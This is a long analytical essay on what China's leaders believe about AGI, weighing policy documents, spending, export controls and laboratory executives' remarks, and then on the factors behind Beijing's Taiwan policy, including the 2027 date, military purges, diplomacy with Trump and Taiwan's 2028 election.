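These programmes show that officials could use the term AGI, and fund work on it, without breaking with Party policy. They are weaker evidence of what Xi believes. Local governments in China compete for investment and use whatever label is in favour, and Chan found that Beijing's measures support much the same computing, data and applications as any other AI policy. ChinaTalk reports that the industry ministry made AGI a priority in one round of funding, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and that the projects aimed at data centres of just 1,024 chips. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000.

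Jamestown's argument about the central government depends more on interpretation. It treats AI Plus as proof that the leadership has adopted AGI as a goal, though Chan cites the same document because it does not mention AGI. Jamestown also reads Xi's 2018 call for breakthroughs as reflecting an ambition to build AGI, "even if the term itself was not used". By that standard, almost any ambitious science policy would be evidence of wanting to build AGI.

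The full 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, a month after Chan's essay, is better evidence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a line in which the planners promise to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Party's recommendations five months earlier had not listed AGI among the industries of the future. The Chinese term is also less ambiguous here. The plan's next sentence calls general-purpose models 通用大模型, so the drafters had a separate name for systems like ChatGPT and presumably meant something more by 通用人工智能.

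AGI is therefore now a goal of national research policy, and it is no longer true, if it ever was, that Beijing has no interest in it. But the phrase "explore pathways" is mild. The line sets no date and comes after a list of other research areas, such as robots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It reads like support for a field of science. A government that expected AGI to settle the contest with America within the plan's five years would probably want more than exploration.

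William Hannas and his colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think outsiders may be looking for the wrong kind of AGI programme. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that giving AI real problems to solve, in a city with some 2,000 research and high-tech companies, supports "China's march to general AI". On this theory, AI would become general by dealing with factories, traffic and hospitals, so AI Plus might be a route to AGI. The theory is hard to test, because a government that only wanted productive factories would act the same way. Still, it means that the lack of giant data centres does not prove that China has no ambition to build AGI.

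### The case that control comes first

A third group of observers thinks the Party cares less about when AGI arrives than about keeping control of the technology. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear about AI"), introduces a French translation of the September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. When American AI executives called for slower development that month, China's leaders and technology bosses said little about runaway AI, and Puel concludes that the Party worries mostly about losing political control.

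The essay supports him. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen warned that hostile forces use AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, that foreign intelligence agencies use it to collect state secrets, and that Chinese users leak data by typing it into foreign chatbots. All of these are already happening or could happen with existing technology, so none depends on AGI.

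Chen's list comes from a security minister rather than from Xi, and a concern for control does not rule out ambition. In Cowhig's English version (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between major powers. Summarising Xi's policy, he urges China to mobilise resources nationwide and, in the same sentence, to emphasise applications. Parts of that sentence could be quoted as evidence either that Beijing is racing or that it is not.

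In April Chen had listed six kinds of threat to China in an article for *Qiushi*. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) reports that they included, as separate threats, the technology contest between great powers and separatism in Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. Senior officials rarely mention the two subjects in one text.

### Spending and the missing central project

A government's spending is harder to fake than its publications. Cowhig lists the six fields that AI Plus covers: science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. International cooperation mostly means AI aid and diplomacy, and four of the other five fields are about putting AI to use. Science is the exception because it includes automated research, which would also be the first step towards recursive self-improvement. But the policy groups automated research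 with AI tools for the humanities.

Chinese AI spending was modest by American standards when ChinaTalk compared the two in early 2025. An earlier state AI "megaproject" had spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. The Bank of China promised one trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, or $28 billion a year, but this was for everything from chips to robots and new materials. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, planned to invest $52.4 billion over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. In 2024, Amazon spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion. These figures are now old and cover only the biggest spenders, but they suggest that China was investing heavily in AI without betting everything on it.

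Low spending doesn't necessarily mean that China's leaders doubt AGI, because under American export controls even a government that believed in it could not solve a chip shortage with money. How China distributed its chips is better evidence of what its leaders believe than how many it had. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but they ended up in many small clusters that often stood idle. A shortage explains why China has fewer chips than America, but not why nobody gathered the ones it had into large clusters.

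The obvious model for a central AGI project is "two bombs, one satellite", the crash programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964 and put its first satellite into orbit in 1970. ChinaTalk found that Xi invokes it in general terms but has not organised anything like it for AGI. A year later Chan saw no sign that the state was taking over Alibaba's and Tencent's data centres. Beijing is building a national computing network, but officials describe it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered machines. Chan adds that a government racing to build AGI would have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as America would sell, whereas Beijing restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers.

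China could still have a secret AGI project. Chan doubts it, partly because a government trying to hide its interest in AGI would be unlikely to let its companies discuss it so freely. But companies could talk openly while the government ran a classified programme. A stronger reason for doubt is that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and some of the few hundred people who know how to do it, and Chinese companies would notice if all of these went missing. A small secret programme might escape notice, but it would not amount to a sprint for AGI.

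### The new limits on models and people

In February 2026, Chan also suggested watching whether Beijing would keep letting leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, because a government that thought AGI would decide world power would want to stop them. Beijing began to change its position within months.

In April China's state planner ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In May Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials later met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and discussed keeping foreigners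 away from the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence.

The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October were milder. They covered 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. But foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, open-source exports would need only a simplified licence, and technology that companies had already made public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Less than a week later, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to keep releasing models openly and to license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In August, Webster had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing wanted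 both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The October rules let Beijing postpone that decision while giving it the power to act.

Beijing now protects advanced AI as a strategic asset, but not necessarily because it fears AGI. Two people familiar with the summer meetings told reporters that the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos, a model the American company Anthropic built for cybersecurity professionals, could exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against China. The commerce ministry likewise justified its controls by citing AI that writes and modifies malicious software without human help. These concerns are about a specific ability that an existing model has. Still, Mythos gave Chinese officials a concrete example of how an American lead in AI might hurt them, which may make it easier for them to imagine such a lead becoming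 decisive.

### What the laboratory leaders think

The heads of China's AI companies are far more explicit about AGI than the country's politicians. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made the most candid statement when he spoke to investors for nearly four hours in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July, and one of the investors confirmed it, according to 李 and 温 (2026) in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in his closed-door meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?"). DeepSeek did not answer their questions. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, cautioned that software had transcribed the recording and AI had tidied up the text, so individual figures may be wrong.

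Liang described AI progress as a staircase. In 2025 the step was chain of thought, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and in 2026 it was agents. He expects the next step to be continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge after its training ends. Liang expects a model that can do this to be capable of almost everything people do, including research on its own successor, and he calls this point the singularity. He is describing recursive self-improvement without using the term, and he heads a company that Xi has personally honoured. The last step would be robots that can do housework and look after the elderly. When an investor asked when continual learning would arrive, Liang gave no date.

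Liang also did not describe AGI as a prize that one country would win. He told the investors that AI might produce many enormous companies, that Anthropic's lead in AI for programming would soon disappear, and that history would abandon anyone who tried to keep all the benefits. He expects China to become the world's biggest and cheapest producer of AI, as it has in other industries. The dangers of AGI never came up, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang was raising money for a company that trails its American rivals and gives its models away, so he had reason to argue that being first matters little. But DeepSeek has given up a lot of revenue by working this way, which suggests that he believes it.

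Other executives have gone further. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in 2025 that the industry regards AGI as a certainty and that AI will go on to become a superintelligence able to improve itself. He had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic, because Alibaba sells the computing such AI would run on. Earlier that year he had argued that an AI able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry, since wages make up half of world GDP. In November 2026 jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, which would explain why they are excited about self-improvement and seldom sound afraid of it.

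China's top leaders have some exposure to these views. Xi and Premier Li Qiang both met Liang in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous. A year later Li met Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, who also says he is working towards AGI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI.

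But access does not guarantee influence. At Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, the best seats went to hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD. Liang's talk with the premier was supposedly about the government's annual report, which went on to promise AI Plus, wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones. The evidence that warnings have got through is better. The OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026) records that in June, three weeks before Xi's Shanghai speech, Li said humanity might end up "losing control" of AI if governments delayed regulation. Neither man has made a comparable remark repeating the companies' predictions about self-improving AI.

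Evidence of this kind may become scarcer. DeepSeek suspended a round of fundraising days after Liang's comments spread online, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Other founders will have concluded that it is unwise to speculate about US-Chinese competition, even in private.

### How far China trails

The best American models are still ahead, by between a few months and a year and a half. The higher figure comes from Liang, who puts the lag at 12 to 18 months, with a twentieth of the computing power, in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) ("Highlights of Liang Wenfeng's financing meeting"), a digest of the leaked transcript. He expected Chinese models to be able to replace foreign ones for ordinary purposes within the year, but said this would not be AGI.

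Models released after he spoke suggest a smaller gap. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot released in July, scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than its competitors. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 also came close to the leading American models. The Wire China argues that these models came as a surprise because analysts had taken Beijing's focus on applications to mean that Chinese laboratories were not working at the frontier. However, benchmarks can make the gap look smaller than it is, because companies tune their models to do well on them and outsiders cannot test models that American companies have not released.

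The gap in resources is much wider. Liang said that the world's largest models use about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each step of their work, while the largest Chinese models use only tens of billions. Training a model with 800 billion would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's best. He said DeepSeek could not afford this even if it spent all of its 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). He attributes every other difference between the two countries, including talent, to the gap in resources. Chinese companies have never had enough chips to find out whether models stop improving as they get bigger.

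Xi could draw opposite conclusions from these facts, depending on who briefs him. He could conclude from the benchmarks that China is almost level with America and has no need to take risks, or from the gap in computing power that America may pull away once scale matters most.

### Why the evidence is weak

Xi has reason to hide what he expects, so analysts can learn little from his silence and more from his conduct. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that Xi expects AGI within five years. Suppose also that Xi would avoid mentioning AGI in public 80 percent of the time if he expected it that soon, and 95 percent of the time if he did not. His silence should then lower the estimate only to about 17 percent. Now suppose instead that the analyst sees no central project, and that the chance of seeing none is 40 percent if Xi expects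 AGI and 95 percent if he does not. That would lower the estimate from 20 to about 10 percent, which is still too high to ignore.

Officials also adapt their words to the audience. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's commission on science and technology, promised that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". He may have meant it, but he may also have wanted to calm foreigners who were considering tighter export controls. Warnings about AI also support Beijing's claim to a leading role in writing international rules. Company founders talk to investors and customers, and as ChinaTalk remarks of Liang, someone who is behind has reason to hope that the race is far from over.

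Xi may have poor information. After the recent purges, an official would need courage to report that Xi's policy of technological self-reliance had left China dangerously far behind. But an official who wanted a bigger budget might exaggerate the American threat. Outsiders cannot tell which distortion is stronger, so even an accurate account of the technology would be a poor guide to what Xi believes about it.

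Analysts cause some of the distortion. Chan warns that people in Washington tend to project their own attitudes onto Beijing and assume that China must be racing because America is. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common argument that America cannot slow down because China will not, often made by people who admit that they know little about China. People who want America to slow down have a reason to conclude that China is relaxed about AGI, while those who want more money or fewer rules have a reason to conclude the opposite, and both groups can cite AI Plus as evidence.

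### How likely is each belief?

China's leaders almost certainly believe that **AI is important**. Xi has said so repeatedly since 2018, national plans depend on AI, and the government now restricts the travel of AI researchers and the sale of AI companies.

**AGI is dangerous.** China's leaders very likely believe firmly that AI endangers the Party. Beijing has licensed chatbots and policed their output since 2023, and when its security minister writes about AI, it is almost always about this danger. The leaders' belief that AI endangers humanity is newer and weaker. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control among technical experts and policy advisers, and in 2026 both Xi and Li raised it in public. They probably regard it as a real risk, but they have not agreed to slow down. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research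 on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese writers have no established definition of losing control of AI, which makes it hard to base a policy on it.

China's leadership as a whole probably does not plan on the basis that AGI is near. The Five-Year Plan treats AGI as a subject for exploration, the state has not concentrated its chips, and even Liang, who believes in self-improving AI, will not name a year. I have moderate confidence in this judgement at best, because most of the evidence of what the leaders have done dates from before the models of mid-2026, and Xi could privately expect AGI within a few years without having reorganised the economy around it. Leaders can also change their minds quickly. In an interview quoted by ChinaTalk, the American policy analyst Dean Ball said he was relieved that China did not seem AGI-pilled, because a country that comes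 to the idea late has to pay more to catch up and could take dangerous risks.

**AGI would give a decisive advantage.** Outsiders know least about whether China's leaders hold this belief. The leaders do think that technology decides which countries rise. Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connect Xi's phrase with a familiar Chinese story about what the country suffered for missing earlier technological revolutions. But in that story China fell behind over generations and then recovered, so the lesson is that falling behind is harmful, not that a rival's lead of a few months is permanent. Chinese technologists mostly expect to catch up with whatever America builds, and no published remark by Xi contradicts them. More likely than not, he sees AI as a long contest in which a country's position matters more than when any one invention arrives.

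## What drives Beijing's Taiwan policy apart from AI?

Beijing wanted to rule Taiwan long before anyone in government took AGI seriously, and its reasons have barely changed since. Its reasons for not invading also have little to do with AI. A landing might fail, the United States and Japan might join the war, and the fighting could wreck China's economy. In March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders had no plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed date for unification. A belief about AGI would change Beijing's Taiwan policy only if it outweighed these older considerations, or if the decision was already close.

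### Why Beijing wants Taiwan

Xi's central promise is "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In the Party's version of history, foreign powers humiliated a weak China for a century, and Japan's seizure of Taiwan in 1895 was among the worst humiliations. Chinese officials have called unification "a natural requirement" for rejuvenation, according to the Department of War's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

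The same Pentagon report lists three "core interests" on which Beijing refuses to compromise: the Party's control of China, economic development, and sovereignty over the territory it claims. Taiwan is a matter of sovereignty, but an attack could badly damage economic development, and a failed attack could threaten the Party's control. Xi can therefore sincerely regard Taiwan as non-negotiable and still put off using force for many years.

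The Party's need for legitimacy also gives it reasons both to fight over Taiwan and to avoid a war. The Party faces no competitive elections and bases its right to rule partly on having made China strong again. Pentagon analysts describe it as highly sensitive to domestic criticism that it fails to defend Chinese interests. Xi would find it very hard to do nothing if Taiwan declared independence, even if he expected a war to go badly. But as long as Taiwan's status doesn't change, he can keep telling the public that unification is coming, which he could hardly do after a defeat.

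Xi's personal ambitions are harder to assess. He is 73, and taking Taiwan would achieve something neither Mao Zedong nor Deng Xiaoping managed. In 2013 he told a Taiwanese envoy that the two sides could not pass their political disagreements down from generation to generation. He would be 96 at the official deadline of 2049, so if he wants to complete unification himself, he would have to do it much sooner. But he has not publicly promised to do so, and losing a war would destroy the rest of his legacy.

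China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 requires the state to use "non-peaceful means" in three cases: if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if major incidents occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". A formal declaration of independence would clearly meet the first condition. The law sets no test for the third, and the Party decides when peaceful possibilities have run out. The law therefore gives Xi a legal basis for war whenever he wants one, but rarely forces him to act.

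Beijing's goals may have grown more ambitious since 2005. Pentagon analysts think it now wants to force Taipei into steps towards unification as well as deter independence, partly because official wording has changed. A major Party conference on Taiwan in February 2025 omitted the usual line about the peaceful development of relations, and only one of the government's last five annual work reports used the phrase "peaceful unification". China's Taiwan Affairs Office later confirmed that peaceful unification was still the basic policy, and the Pentagon accepts that the overall strategy has not changed. The omissions look more like a way to add pressure than a decision for war, but they do suggest that Beijing is less content with the status quo than it used to be.

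### What the 2027 date means

The PLA turns 100 in 2027. The Central Military Commission set goals for that year at a meeting in late 2019, and the Party announced them in October 2020. Under the public version, the armed forces are to modernise faster, including through "intelligentisation", the PLA's term for bringing AI and related technology into warfare. It sets no date for taking Taiwan. Chinese media linked the goals to countering American forces in Asia and bringing Taiwan's leaders to the negotiating table on Beijing's terms.

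The PLA has also linked 2027 to three "strategic capabilities", which it has not fully explained. Pentagon analysts take "strategic decisive victory" to mean winning a war over Taiwan with acceptable losses, probably even if the United States joins in. "Strategic counterbalance" would mean having enough nuclear and other deterrent power to keep the United States out or limit what it does. "Strategic deterrence and control" would mean stopping other countries from widening the war or taking advantage of it. The Pentagon concludes from these that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. This conclusion is about capability, and it depends on how the analysts interpret the three terms.

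The idea that 2027 is a date for war comes largely from US officials. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned that China might move against Taiwan within six years. Fox News notes that this period became known as the "Davidson window". William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready for an invasion by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade, but people who repeated his remark often left that out.

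US intelligence agencies went further than Burns in their March 2026 assessment. They found that China's leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and would prefer to take it without force, and that the PLA was making "steady but uneven" progress on the capabilities it would need (Defense News, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). They also judged that Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely challenging and "carry a high risk of failure" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026).

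Some doubt the assessment. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) points out that the public version did not explain its reasoning and appeared while President Trump was taking a friendlier tone towards Beijing. The Washington Times (2026) quoted China experts who called the assessment's findings on Taiwan faulty. But Kowalewski, in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, found little in it surprising, since Beijing has long said that it prefers "peaceful" unification. AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokesman replied that Taiwan was China's internal affair.

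The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. An army can aim to be ready for a war by a certain date even if its political leaders have no plan to start one. The weaker point in the agencies' assessment is that it covers only what China's leaders "currently" plan. A full invasion would take months of preparation that satellites could see, so the agencies have some basis for a judgement about 2027 but far less for one about 2030.

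### The costs of an attack

Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from the mainland at the nearest point. To invade, the PLA, which has not fought a war since 1979, would have to cross that water under attack from missiles, mines and drones, land on one of the few suitable beaches, capture a port or airfield, and then keep tens of thousands of troops supplied by sea.

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines how well the PLA might fight, based on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and other countries who had dealt directly with Chinese forces. It finds that the PLA has improved almost across the board but still has serious weaknesses. Each unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who could disagree in the middle of a battle. The army, navy and air force are not used to operating together. The PLA may also struggle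 to find and hit targets it has not planned for, such as mobile missile launchers.

Jones and colleagues also call submarine warfare an Achilles' heel of the Chinese navy. This matters a great deal for Taiwan because American submarines could attack China's transport ships. Another weakness they describe, the difficulty of supplying forces far from China, matters less because Taiwan is close.

American intervention is the hardest case that the PLA plans for. Chinese missiles and aircraft can now threaten targets as far as 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles away, and in large enough numbers they could seriously disrupt American operations in the region. But many of the US aircraft closest to Taiwan are in Japan. If China attacked their bases at the start, it would bring Japan into the war, and if it didn't, American forces could use them. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi,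 described a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as a potential "survival-threatening situation", a legal term that can allow Japan to use force even if it hasn't been attacked. Chinese leaders evidently took the remark seriously, and responded by cancelling flights and cultural exchanges and banning Japanese seafood again.

The economic costs would probably last longer than the fighting. Bloomberg modelled a war between the United States and China over Taiwan and estimated that it would cost around $10 trillion, somewhat less than a tenth of annual world output. China imports most of its oil and exports a large share of its manufactures, so it would suffer badly even if the war went well. The war would also endanger TSMC's chip factories. Some observers think these factories give China a reason to invade, while others think they deter it from invading.

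Beijing has watched what happened to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Pentagon found that Chinese military writers now expect a major war to bring blockades, isolation and comprehensive sanctions, and worry that it would drag on. Their answer is to prepare the whole country. Ha (2026) judged in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* that China was probably improving its ability to mobilise civilian resources for military use. Such preparations gradually weaken one reason against war, China's vulnerability to sanctions and a long conflict, though they do not show that Xi has decided to fight.

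### The purges

The cases against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the two top commanders under investigation since January, are mostly over. *China removes top generals from Military Commission* (The News International, 2026) reports that both men lost their seats on the state's Central Military Commission in August. In September the Politburo expelled them from the Party and the armed forces. Both had combat experience, which hardly any serving Chinese general has. *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) notes that Zhang fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam and Liu in the border clashes of the 1980s.

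Xi has begun to fill the military posts left vacant by his purges. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands by August, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts. General Zhang Shengmin, who has since joined the Politburo, led the purges, according to Wright's *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (2026).

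For the next year or two the purges probably make an attack less likely. An invasion of Taiwan would be one of the most complicated military operations in history, and commanders who barely know their jobs or one another would have to run it. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) describes similar doubts about China's readiness for war. Corruption, the official reason for many of the dismissals, gives Xi another reason for caution, because he cannot be sure that his missiles work or that his officers are telling him the truth about them. Jones and colleagues mention defective weapons, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records.

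The longer-term effect could be the opposite. If Xi is removing corrupt or incompetent officers, the PLA may be a better force by 2030. If he is choosing replacements mainly for their loyalty, which Jones and colleagues consider possible, the new generals may be less capable and less willing to tell him that an invasion would fail. Meanwhile, weapons programmes have continued. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, sees disruption and progress at the same time, with the 2027 deadline still in force.

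### Ruling Taiwan afterwards

Even a successful invasion would leave Beijing in charge of 23 million people, most of whom do not want it there. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor 2026) describes how Chinese scholars have studied this problem more urgently over the past decade. In August 2024, researchers at a think tank in the mainland city of Xiamen published a paper urging Beijing to set up a shadow government for Taiwan immediately. They admitted that opposition to unification had deepened on the island, that the system China used in Hong Kong after 1997 would not suit Taiwan, and that many Chinese officials did not understand even the basics of Taiwanese society. The paper soon disappeared from the Chinese internet.

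Blanchette and McGregor estimate how many people Beijing might treat as enemies. About 7 percent of Taiwanese adults, or 1.3 million people, support declaring independence immediately, and even more want permanent separation without a declaration. About a third of voters, some 6.5 million people, identify with the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which the Chinese Communist Party regards as a breeding ground for separatism. Civil servants, lawyers, journalists and business leaders would have to show loyalty to Beijing or risk losing their jobs or going to prison.

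The Party has carried out repression on a huge scale before. From 2017, authorities in Xinjiang, in China's far west, put as many as a million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and others into camps and prisons. But Taiwan is a rich democracy with a free press, independent courts and close ties to the world economy. Blanchette and McGregor expect the burden of ruling it by force to last for decades and to affect politics in China itself.

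It is unclear how much the difficulty of ruling Taiwan restrains Xi. The Xiamen researchers saw it as a reason to prepare rather than to give up, and governments that start wars have often underestimated what comes afterwards. The difficulty probably gives Xi more reason to prefer a negotiated surrender to a conquest, because Taiwan's institutions might keep working after a surrender, while an invasion would destroy or alienate many of them.

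### Xi, Trump and the arms package

Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, and Xi seems to have become less worried about American policy on Taiwan over the year. In Beijing in May he warned that the two countries could "come into conflict" if Washington handled the issue "improperly", ABC News reports. At the Washington summit in September both leaders treated Taiwan as an issue they would agree to disagree on. In Shenzhen in November Xi used the milder phrase "great turbulence" in relations, and said that the United States must "keep doing the right thing". The word "keep" implies that he was fairly satisfied with existing American policy.

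The United States was also withholding weapons from Taiwan. Trump still had not approved the $14 billion package, which includes missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defences. At the November meeting, he and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive" and strategically stable relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). If Xi thinks he can reduce American support for Taiwan by bargaining, he has less reason to fight and good reason not to alarm Trump.

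American support continues, however. ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) reports that the earlier $11 billion package is going ahead and that Taiwan received five long-delayed F-16 fighters in October and November. In the summer the unofficial US embassy in Taipei published a photograph of American and Taiwanese coast guards on a joint patrol, something Washington rarely acknowledges. The delays may be due more to short supply than to politics. Taiwan is waiting for almost $30 billion of American weapons, and the US military has been using some of the same missiles in its war with Iran. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence scholar, said that manufacturers could not make enough of them quickly.

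China kept up military pressure during the diplomacy. In late December 2025, less than two weeks after the $11 billion sale, the PLA began an exercise around Taiwan called "Justice Mission 2025" and closed areas of sea and airspace for live firing, as NOSI's *The Pentagon's New China Report* (2025) records. In exercises in 2024, it had practised blocking access to key ports. Drills like these punish Taipei and Washington, train the troops and make large deployments look routine. They could also make it harder to recognise the start of a real attack.

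### Taiwan's 2028 election

Taiwan will elect a president in January 2028, and the DPP, the party Beijing likes least, has gained ground. It won 10 of the 22 top posts in local elections on 28 November 2026, up from five in 2022. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) concludes that a DPP victory in the 2028 national elections is now more likely. *Taiwan's Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that President Lai's approval rating has passed 50 percent and that forecasters expect the economy to grow by more than 13 percent, its fastest rate in almost half a century.

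The Kuomintang kept Taipei and New Taipei but lost Taichung, the second-largest city. It has no obvious presidential candidate, and its chair, the openly pro-China Cheng Li-wun, is Taiwan's most unpopular major politician. It will probably need a deal with the smaller Taiwan People's Party to avoid splitting the opposition vote. Local issues decided most of the contests, though, and the Council thinks the Kuomintang did well enough to keep Beijing from panicking.

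These elections matter because of the third condition in the Anti-Secession Law. As long as the Kuomintang has a real chance of governing, Xi can tell himself and his colleagues that peaceful unification is still possible. He also has reason to avoid a crisis before the vote. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan shortly before the island's first direct presidential election, and Lee Teng-hui, the candidate Beijing most wanted to hurt, won with 54 percent. A fourth straight DPP win in 2028 would not force Xi to act, but it would make patience harder to defend inside the Communist Party.

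### Is the danger rising?

Those who think so point mainly to the military balance. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a Washington defence consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) concludes that America has used up so much of its arsenal that it can no longer deter an attack on Taiwan, and calls for a two-year sprint to rebuild. Taiwan is rearming too. It has promised to raise defence spending to 5 percent of GDP, and in August its legislature passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion ($7.3 billion) for drones and other unmanned systems, according to *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026).

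If American weapons stocks are low now and will recover by about 2028, and if Taiwan will have many more drones by 2032, Xi might do better to attack soon than to wait. This is an argument for preventive war, and it doesn't depend on AI. But attacking soon would mean fighting during the worst disruption to the PLA's high command in decades. Xi probably wouldn't have purged his most experienced generals in 2026 if he had meant to invade in 2027, unless he thought their disloyalty was a bigger danger than the enemy.

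Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that the 2027 countdown is misleading. Liu grew up in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, when people there expected a war. Today the province is building railways, industrial parks and an international airport three kilometres from Taiwanese-held Kinmen, and it subsidises companies that hire young Taiwanese. Liu takes this as a sign that Beijing is planning for decades of economic integration, backed by pressure short of war.

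The investment is weaker evidence than it looks, because troops can also use railways and airports, and governments have built close to a future front line before. Russia opened an international airport at Rostov-on-Don, near the Ukrainian border, in 2017 and stopped civilian flights there when it invaded in 2022. Liu argues more persuasively that Beijing believes in its strategy and has no pressing reason to abandon it as long as Taiwan does not declare independence.

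The two camps disagree less about the next year than about the years after it. China's ability to attack Taiwan is growing, but there is no public evidence that Beijing has decided to use it. The most dangerous period may begin in 2028, when the DPP could be starting a fourth consecutive term and Xi's new generals will have had time to settle into their posts. By then Xi may also know whether bargaining with Trump has worked.

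## Could fear of an American lead in AGI push Beijing to attack Taiwan?

It could, but Xi would have to believe four things: that AGI is near, that the United States will build it first, that being first will decide the balance of power, and that a war over Taiwan would slow the Americans enough to justify fighting it. Nothing he has said in public shows that he believes all four. The danger still deserves attention because even a cautious leader could have a good reason to fight now if he expects his country to be at a rival's mercy in five years.

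### Why a weakening country might start a war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two countries can almost always find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that they fight anyway partly because governments bluff and hide their strength, and partly because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, which theorists call a commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger will be able to demand more later, and no court can hold it to promises it made when it was weaker. Robert Powell developed this point in 2006, showing that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know exactly how strong the other is. Such a war is preventive, meaning that the declining country starts it because it expects to be worse off later.

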